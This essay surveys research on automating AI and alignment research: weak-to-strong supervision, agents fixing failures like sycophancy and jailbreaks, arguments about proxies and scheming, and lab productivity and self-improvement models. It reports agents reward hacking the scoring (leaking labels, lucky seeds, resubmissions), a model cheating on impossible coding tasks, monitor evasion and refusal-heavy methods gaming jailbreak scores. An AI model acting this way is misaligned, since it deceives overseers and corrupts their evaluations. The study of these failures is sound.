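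Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at the $150 an hour that METR assumes for speedrunners, their labour would have cost about $17,000, similar to the cost of the agents.

Some of the agents' methods are simple. In one, the student trains first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. That alone gave a PGR of 0.68. The agents did best when each started from a different, vaguely worded direction. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that without such directions the agents soon settled on similar ideas and ended at almost three times the researchers' score.

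### Do the methods work elsewhere?

The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions without limit and saw their PGR on the test questions each time, so they were choosing methods by their test scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set.

Better evidence comes from two methods that the team applied to new tasks, judging whether a maths answer or a program is correct, after retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline there. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

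The team also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The full report identifies the method as one that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the most effective method. The result therefore doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would do in production.

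The way this method works helps explain the result. It combines the teacher's label with the student's own guess, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives answer A a 30% chance of being better, and the teacher, which is right 60% of the time, picks A. The combined probability for A is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39

so the method overrules the teacher and favours B. If the student's guess is 50%, the result is 0.60 and the teacher's label stands. On the production data the model's guesses were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked only for a one-letter answer, and they suspect that letting the model reason first would produce more useful guesses.

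The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others kept lucky random seeds or used the scoring server's replies to infer some of the true labels. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Testing on harder questions did not expose the shortcuts in the maths and code data, because the same shortcuts worked on those questions too. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

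Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. Better security would not remove another limit of their own target, because calculating PGR requires true labels, which people supervising a model beyond their own abilities would not have. Anthropic hopes to use a method that works across many tasks to train agents on fuzzier work, such as planning research projects, where nobody could compute a PGR to confirm that the method had worked.

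### Ten failures and one score

Sycophancy and deception are easier to score because researchers can provoke them in today's models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, invents variations on it, and fine-tunes the model to respond better. The agent's target is a model that fails on fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts, loses no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and is overly defensive on as few harmless prompts as possible.

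A3 reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's sycophancy to 5.3% on test prompts that the agent had generated and set aside. On an independent benchmark, sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but when a system writes both the training data and the test, the test is likely to overstate the improvement.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, August) used mostly public benchmarks instead. It covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking, privacy violations, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method they tried had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not see the test questions or train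 the model on a stronger model's answers.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the original model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. An invented example shows how it differs from an ordinary average:

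| Method | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the format of A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Improves the behaviour generally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ordinary average ranks the method that exploits two formats above the general improvement, and the geometric mean reverses that order. The geometric mean also rewards work on the weakest benchmark. For the first method, raising the fraction on C from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the score by 26%, while raising the fraction on A from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it by less than 2%. The score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

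The geometric mean does not guard against a trick that raises every benchmark score at once. For example, a model that refuses all requests resists every jailbreak. The researchers therefore rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on academic questions, school maths or following instructions. They also kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and ran behavioural audits with Petri, a tool that uses a model judge to score the worst behaviour in each conversation.

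According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing made behaviour safer in nearly all the audits and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### Optimizing one benchmark

Yueh-Han and colleagues also tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to optimize. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

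The same thing happened with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark, and all three made progress on their own benchmark. The winning methods changed the average score on benchmarks they were not optimized for by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An agent judged on a single jailbreak benchmark alone would also have kept methods that made models refuse too many harmless prompts. On the jailbreak test StrongREJECT, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusals closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. Across the jailbreak tests, some rejected methods left a model answering only 6% of harmless prompts, when the check required 58%.

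These experiments are good evidence for using several benchmarks, but they don't show how many are enough. Yueh-Han and colleagues found that the benefit depends on which benchmark the agents optimize and is hard to predict. They recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

### What the checks let through

The capability check was too imprecise to show that the models had kept their abilities. It used 200 to 300 questions per benchmark and rejected a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's, so a drop of about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop is within the noise, but if the methods had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The methods probably made the models worse at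 following instructions.

The audits also show less progress on deception than the benchmarks do. The agents closed more than 80% of the benchmark gap, but in three-turn audits, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the reported method lowered the score from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the distance to 1. Prompt injection improved much more, with the score falling from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the distance.

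Optimizing further against the benchmarks may stop improving audit results. On deception, a method from the middle of the agents' leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method achieved 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. Yueh-Han and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these failures, so it is unclear whether the gains stop or only slow.

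In a larger experiment, twelve agents worked for a week on a related set of ten failures at once, training a 32-billion-parameter model with the audit as the target. The highest-scoring version got 48.0 but failed the check for excessive refusals. The best accepted version scored 21.6 and was exactly at the refusal limit. With hundreds of attempts, agents can find versions that only just pass a check, so the result depends largely on where the researchers set the limit.

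The researchers also had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, the agents closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agents optimized for the same kind of audit used to compare the models. The score on that audit is impressive, but it is weak evidence that so little data could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

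A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and Yueh-Han and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could succeed.

### Agents and experienced researchers

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

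The researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. One benchmark without improvement is enough for a zero, though, and a second attempt might have fixed it. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception while the human proposals closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%. Yueh-Han and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

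In a fairer test, 30 teams of agents started from a human proposal and another 30 chose their own starting point. Both groups could iterate, and their final scores were similar. So agents that have a reliable score and a survey of the literature seem to gain little from an expert's first idea.

The agents mostly refined published techniques, as they did on the speedrun. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers accepted only proposals that a model judge considered novel, the benchmark scores were as good or better. But in the audits, the novel method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy, so the benchmarks alone could not have shown which novel method to keep.

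### The case against relying on proxies

In May, before the ten-failure study came out, Bowkis and colleagues argued that, even without sabotage by the research agents, automated alignment research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe. Their argument concerns the final step, in which a developer combines all the evidence to estimate the probability that its next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

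Developers cannot measure this directly, because they can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They rely instead on proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and measurements of a model's internal states. Someone must then judge how well each proxy predicts behaviour in real use, especially since a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

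Combining the evidence is also difficult because the studies may share a mistake. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming, and each would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that would make them miss the scheming, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10%. Agents with the same weights and training data are more likely to share such mistakes than a varied group of people.

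Human review removes the errors that people are good at noticing. If a set of papers contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, reviewers who catch 95% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones leave 5 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones. Training agents to win reviewers' approval has the same effect, because the agents learn to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents' mistakes may look unlike human ones, and that the volume of their work may force reviewers to hurry.

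In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake. But a developer might deploy a powerful model based on a wrong assessment before anyone finds the error, and the result could be catastrophic.

### Does a benchmark settle the matter?

Yueh-Han and colleagues reply that their research avoids the problem, because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." This is partly right. Scores on the other benchmarks showed whether the methods developed on one were too narrow, so nobody had to give an opinion. Researchers can repeat such tests safely, since a sycophantic model with 2 billion parameters does little harm in a laboratory. For failures like these, alignment research has the feedback that corrects errors in other sciences.

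People still decided which failures to study, which benchmarks to use and how much capability loss to accept. They approved each benchmark after reading roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers. Model judges also graded the answers on some benchmarks. The scores can show that a method reduced deception on these tests, but someone has to judge whether it would do so in a deployed model. That judgement matters because the benchmark and audit results for deception differed.

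Shared errors are a concern here too. Claude models proposed the methods, looked for cheating, ran the audits and graded them, so a weakness common to these models could affect every stage. The hidden benchmarks reduce this risk because most come from other research groups and some don't need a model as a judge.

Bowkis and colleagues offer little evidence about how common undetected errors are. They cite Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but people caught those attempts, and the paper acknowledges that many current errors are easy to catch. The weak-to-strong study gives their argument some support, since its researchers predicted none of the hacks and outside tests missed some. But the researchers still found the hacks by inspecting the agents' work, and a count of errors found this way can't include any that nobody detected.

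The two papers mostly make claims about different tasks. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with judging whether a powerful model is scheming, whereas Yueh-Han and colleagues limit their results to failures that benchmarks or audits can measure. The ten-failure study also lists problems that its approach does not cover, including some failures that are too new or rare to have a benchmark and others that may appear only after days of work by an agent. The researchers did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

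Agents may eventually write the missing benchmarks as well. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in such a benchmark would affect all the research that optimizes for it. People invented PGR and selected the benchmarks for the ten failures, but A3 already generates many of its own tests.

### Automating the work on evaluation

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Carlsmith is more hopeful. He divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as the loss. In what he calls normal science, people interpret experiments and test those interpretations with more experiments. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall safety strategy, people may have no way to evaluate the work except by thinking and arguing about it.

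He thinks much alignment research is normal science, about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. People have a good record of judging work in those fields, despite many mistakes, so he expects agents to be able to help with alignment research. The agents' experiments could then improve the methods people use to evaluate everything else.

Agents could, for example, run many experiments on scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. They could also study models' internal workings, or how behaviour learned on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. Carlsmith calls this second kind of research process-focused evaluation, because it helps people decide whether to trust the system that produced the research as well as the research itself. Both kinds of evidence could help people assess conceptual work.

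He also sets an easier target than solving alignment for a superintelligence. The agents would only need to match the best human researchers, which makes their work easier to evaluate. He doesn't claim this is certain to succeed. Scalable oversight may not be enough for hard problems, and a scheming model could distort the experiments meant to detect it. He also accepts that combining the results into a safety assessment is partly conceptual work.

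Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would give some of this research a clear target. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would look for them with the help of other agents. The target would be the share of hidden errors found, which an agent could try to raise. Researchers could also measure how much an oversight method helps non-experts answer questions that otherwise only experts can answer.

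PGR works similarly, since the researchers know the true labels and hide them from the agents. Such targets let agents improve evaluation methods without a person judging each attempt. But the hidden errors will be of kinds that someone knew how to plant or that an agent produced on request. A method that finds 90% of them might find far fewer of the mistakes that agents make unintentionally, and measuring that difference would require experts to check real research in detail.

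## Which research directions can run at software speed, and which wait on judgment?

An agent can test a hundred changes to an optimizer overnight, but it may take years to learn whether a laboratory chose the right research agenda. Most machine learning research falls between these two. The table rates ten directions on the five questions to ask of any target and lists what limits the loop once agents do the routine work. Kernels are the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. The ratings are rough and apply to the targets researchers usually choose.

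| Research direction | Resources for one reading | Noise | Do experts agree on its meaning? | Easy to game? | Does it track the goal? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels and training speed | Seconds to minutes | Low with repeated timing | Yes | Not if the timer and tests are locked | Closely | Compute |
| Optimizers | Minutes on a small model | Very low | Yes | Not if scoring is locked | Yes, if the gain lasts at scale | Compute |
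| Architecture | Minutes to days | Very low | Yes, on fixed data | Not if scoring is locked | Well for large gains, loosely for tiny ones | Compute |
| Data selection | A training run and several tests | Moderate | Partly | Yes | Partly | Compute, then judgment |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | About two hours | Moderate | Yes | Yes, if test questions leak | For the tasks tested | Waiting time |
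| Assistant quality | Seconds for a model judge, a minute for a person | High | No | Yes | Partly | Judgment |
| Long agent tasks | Hours, and over $100,000 for a thorough suite | High | Partly | Yes | Partly | Waiting time |
| Interpretability | Minutes to compute, days to interpret | Varies | No | Yes | Uncertain | Judgment |
| Safety evaluation | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Not on what it implies for real use | Yes | Partly | Judgment |
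| Choice of research agenda | Months or years | Very high | No | Yes | Only in hindsight | Judgment |

A lab that is short of compute can buy more GPUs. Waiting time is harder to reduce, because an agent often needs the result of one long job before it can design the next. A shortage of judgment is even harder to fix, because experts take years to train and may disagree.

A research direction can move up the table if someone finds a better target for it. Researchers did this for learning from a weaker teacher by using the performance gap recovered as the target. They still had to judge whether that metric represented the real problem, but they had to do so only once.

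### How much does the human part slow the whole?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose one research cycle takes ten days, two for human judgment and eight for everything else. If agents do the eight days' work 50 times faster, it takes 0.16 days, and the whole cycle takes 2.16 days, which is only 4.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make the cycle more than 5 times faster. Running many projects at once doesn't raise this limit if they all need the same researcher, who can still judge only one every two days.

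Judging less often helps much more than speeding up the agents further:

| When a person judges | Time for ten experiments | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| After every experiment, without agents | 100 days | 1 |
| After every experiment, with agents | 21.6 days | 4.6 |
| After every tenth experiment, with agents | 3.6 days | 28 |
| Never | 1.6 days | 62 |

The third row assumes that reviewing ten experiments together takes no longer than reviewing one. If the joint review takes five days instead of two, the speed-up falls to 15. The agents may also go wrong early in a batch and waste the rest. Even if the reviewer throws away half of all batches, progress is still about 14 times faster than before, provided the reviewer can recognise a bad batch. A held-out test makes that easy when the research is on optimizers, but if a chat model has slowly learned to flatter its judge, the reviewer may approve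 the whole batch.

Judgment isn't the only step that agents can't speed up. If five of the eight days are training runs that take as long as ever, the cycle shrinks only to 7.06 days, a speed-up of 1.4. Judging only every tenth experiment raises the speed-up to 1.9. Training time is then the main limit, and the lab would gain more from faster hardware or smaller test models than from even fewer reviews.

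### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports results on a narrow task that the company gives each model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make that code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training has not become 52 times faster.

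The gains for whole teams are much smaller. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, notes that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. If the fourfold gain is real, Amdahl's law implies that at most a quarter of the original work still takes as long as before.

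Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human code review became a bottleneck, so Claude now checks every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue, and an automated bug check can't identify which of them matter.

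In September Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may rate AI-generated work unreliably, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

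The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that share instantly, while everything else took as long as before, the work overall would be only 1.35 times faster. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest.

Anthropic has already had to ration human judgment in monitoring its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. This saves a lot of time, but it works only if the automated review correctly identifies the transcripts that people most need to see.

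OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI does not report how long the interventions took. A researcher who intervenes only briefly still saves most of the day, but an agent that stops overnight to wait for an answer loses much of its speed advantage.

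Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's available compute had also grown significantly, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, and it doubts that overall progress will grow as fast as its usage figures.

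### A research question without a score

In most of the tasks behind these company figures, a researcher had already decided what to do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could handle a whole project, using the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question, which is close to interpretability, was how a language model's personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has shifted away from what the model can handle.

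For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPUs and internet access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

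The agents' initial ideas were also good, and the reviewers said that these resembled their own early approaches. The agents did worse once their first experiments failed. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. On the other question, it rejected six approaches in 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist, which one reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

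A second agent reviewed each of the research agents' drafts, never recommended acceptance, and named many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as a reward for training better research agents. Their experiment can't show that such a reviewer exists, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

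Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But when they repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw most of the same failures. They could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic restricts its use for frontier AI research. They also don't know how much progress at the leading labs depends on open-ended questions rather than on improving a known score.

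### Will AI take over the checkable work first?

Jason Wei's "verifier's law", from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, implies that agents will automate kernels and optimizers first, and other research directions as people build ways to check them. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Wei's essay, states the prediction in its strongest form: AI will eventually do every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Researchers can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance.

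The results so far fit this order. Agents beat a skilled person at speeding up training code and perform competitively on the speedrun, but they failed on both of the open research questions. Task length confounds this comparison, because the open questions would take people months and the code task takes them hours. A task that is easy to check can still be hard for agents, whose results on competition maths in PostTrainBench were weak.

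Even if the law is right, the checkable work may not be what limits progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, models a system in which two processes use compute and AI can improve only one of them. If each process uses half the compute and agents make one of them 50 times more efficient, total compute use falls from 100 to 51, so the whole system is not quite twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A kernel that already runs at half of the hardware's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

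Cunningham and his co-authors therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the neglected part becomes the bottleneck. They suggest that AI will help most with work such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing architectures, where checking takes more resources. This fits the table, where architecture has a precise small-scale target but confirming a gain takes large runs. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but soon runs out because it reaches only the low branches.

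### Can agents learn research judgment?

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* argues that judgment may not remain a human specialty. It suggests that "research taste" might be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

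Some parts of judgment can be trained on checkable problems. For example, an agent could predict which of two changes will lower the loss more, and a training run would show whether it was right. After thousands of these predictions, the agent might get better at choosing experiments. Elie Bakouch's proposal to train models on the speedrun relies on the same kind of automatic reward.

Anthropic tested models' judgment on 129 moments from real work when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

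With 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. The choice of cases matters more, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had done badly. At 127 other moments, where the human's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these two rates held for all decisions, over two thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be poor for the judge to prefer the model's suggestion more than half the time. An agent that can't tell poor decisions from strong ones would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

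Training on scores can also teach a model the wrong lesson, as when Si and colleagues' model learned to repeat safe changes. Rewarding only the best idea in a batch might avoid this. It is much less clear how to reward an agent for choosing an important question, since the answer may take years and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced.

If judgment can be learned this way, people should need to intervene less often in long tasks, and agents should start to beat human choices that were already good. Agents should also begin to abandon failing approaches on questions like those in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Higher scores on training code would not be evidence for this view, because the verifier's law predicts them anyway.

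Anthropic argues that even if judgment does not improve, agents can let each researcher direct far more work. Its reasoning is that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Agents can do much of this. The argument is plausible, but total progress would still depend on how many directions the researchers can choose and assess.

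### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but each further improvement may also be harder to find. Cunningham and his co-authors ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

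They estimate the return to research as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index. This makes the last quantity about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional index point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

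The economists use Anthropic's staff survey to estimate the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. A 15% gain per point would have made researchers about nine times as productive. So the economists conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, and think even the fourfold figure is too high.

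This conclusion depends on very uncertain numbers. Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is 2.1 and the break-even point falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if research effort has grown faster than they assume, the break-even point rises. That is quite possible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

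The 9% gain per point is also an average over more than a year, and the economists believe the gain per point is increasing. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold rise had come with the last four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point. The available data don't rule this out.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. It adds that a lab could cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and that progress can also be rapid below the threshold. The speed of recent progress is therefore poor evidence of whether a lab has crossed it.

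Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish an acceleration across all AI abilities from a narrower one, in which AI improves quickly at developing algorithms and in other fields with quick checks, such as software and mathematics, but slowly at messier work. They consider the narrower acceleration more likely in the near term. But they also think a system built to optimize benchmarks could discover a method that helps everywhere, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. In a separate note, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill of METR (2026) write that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".
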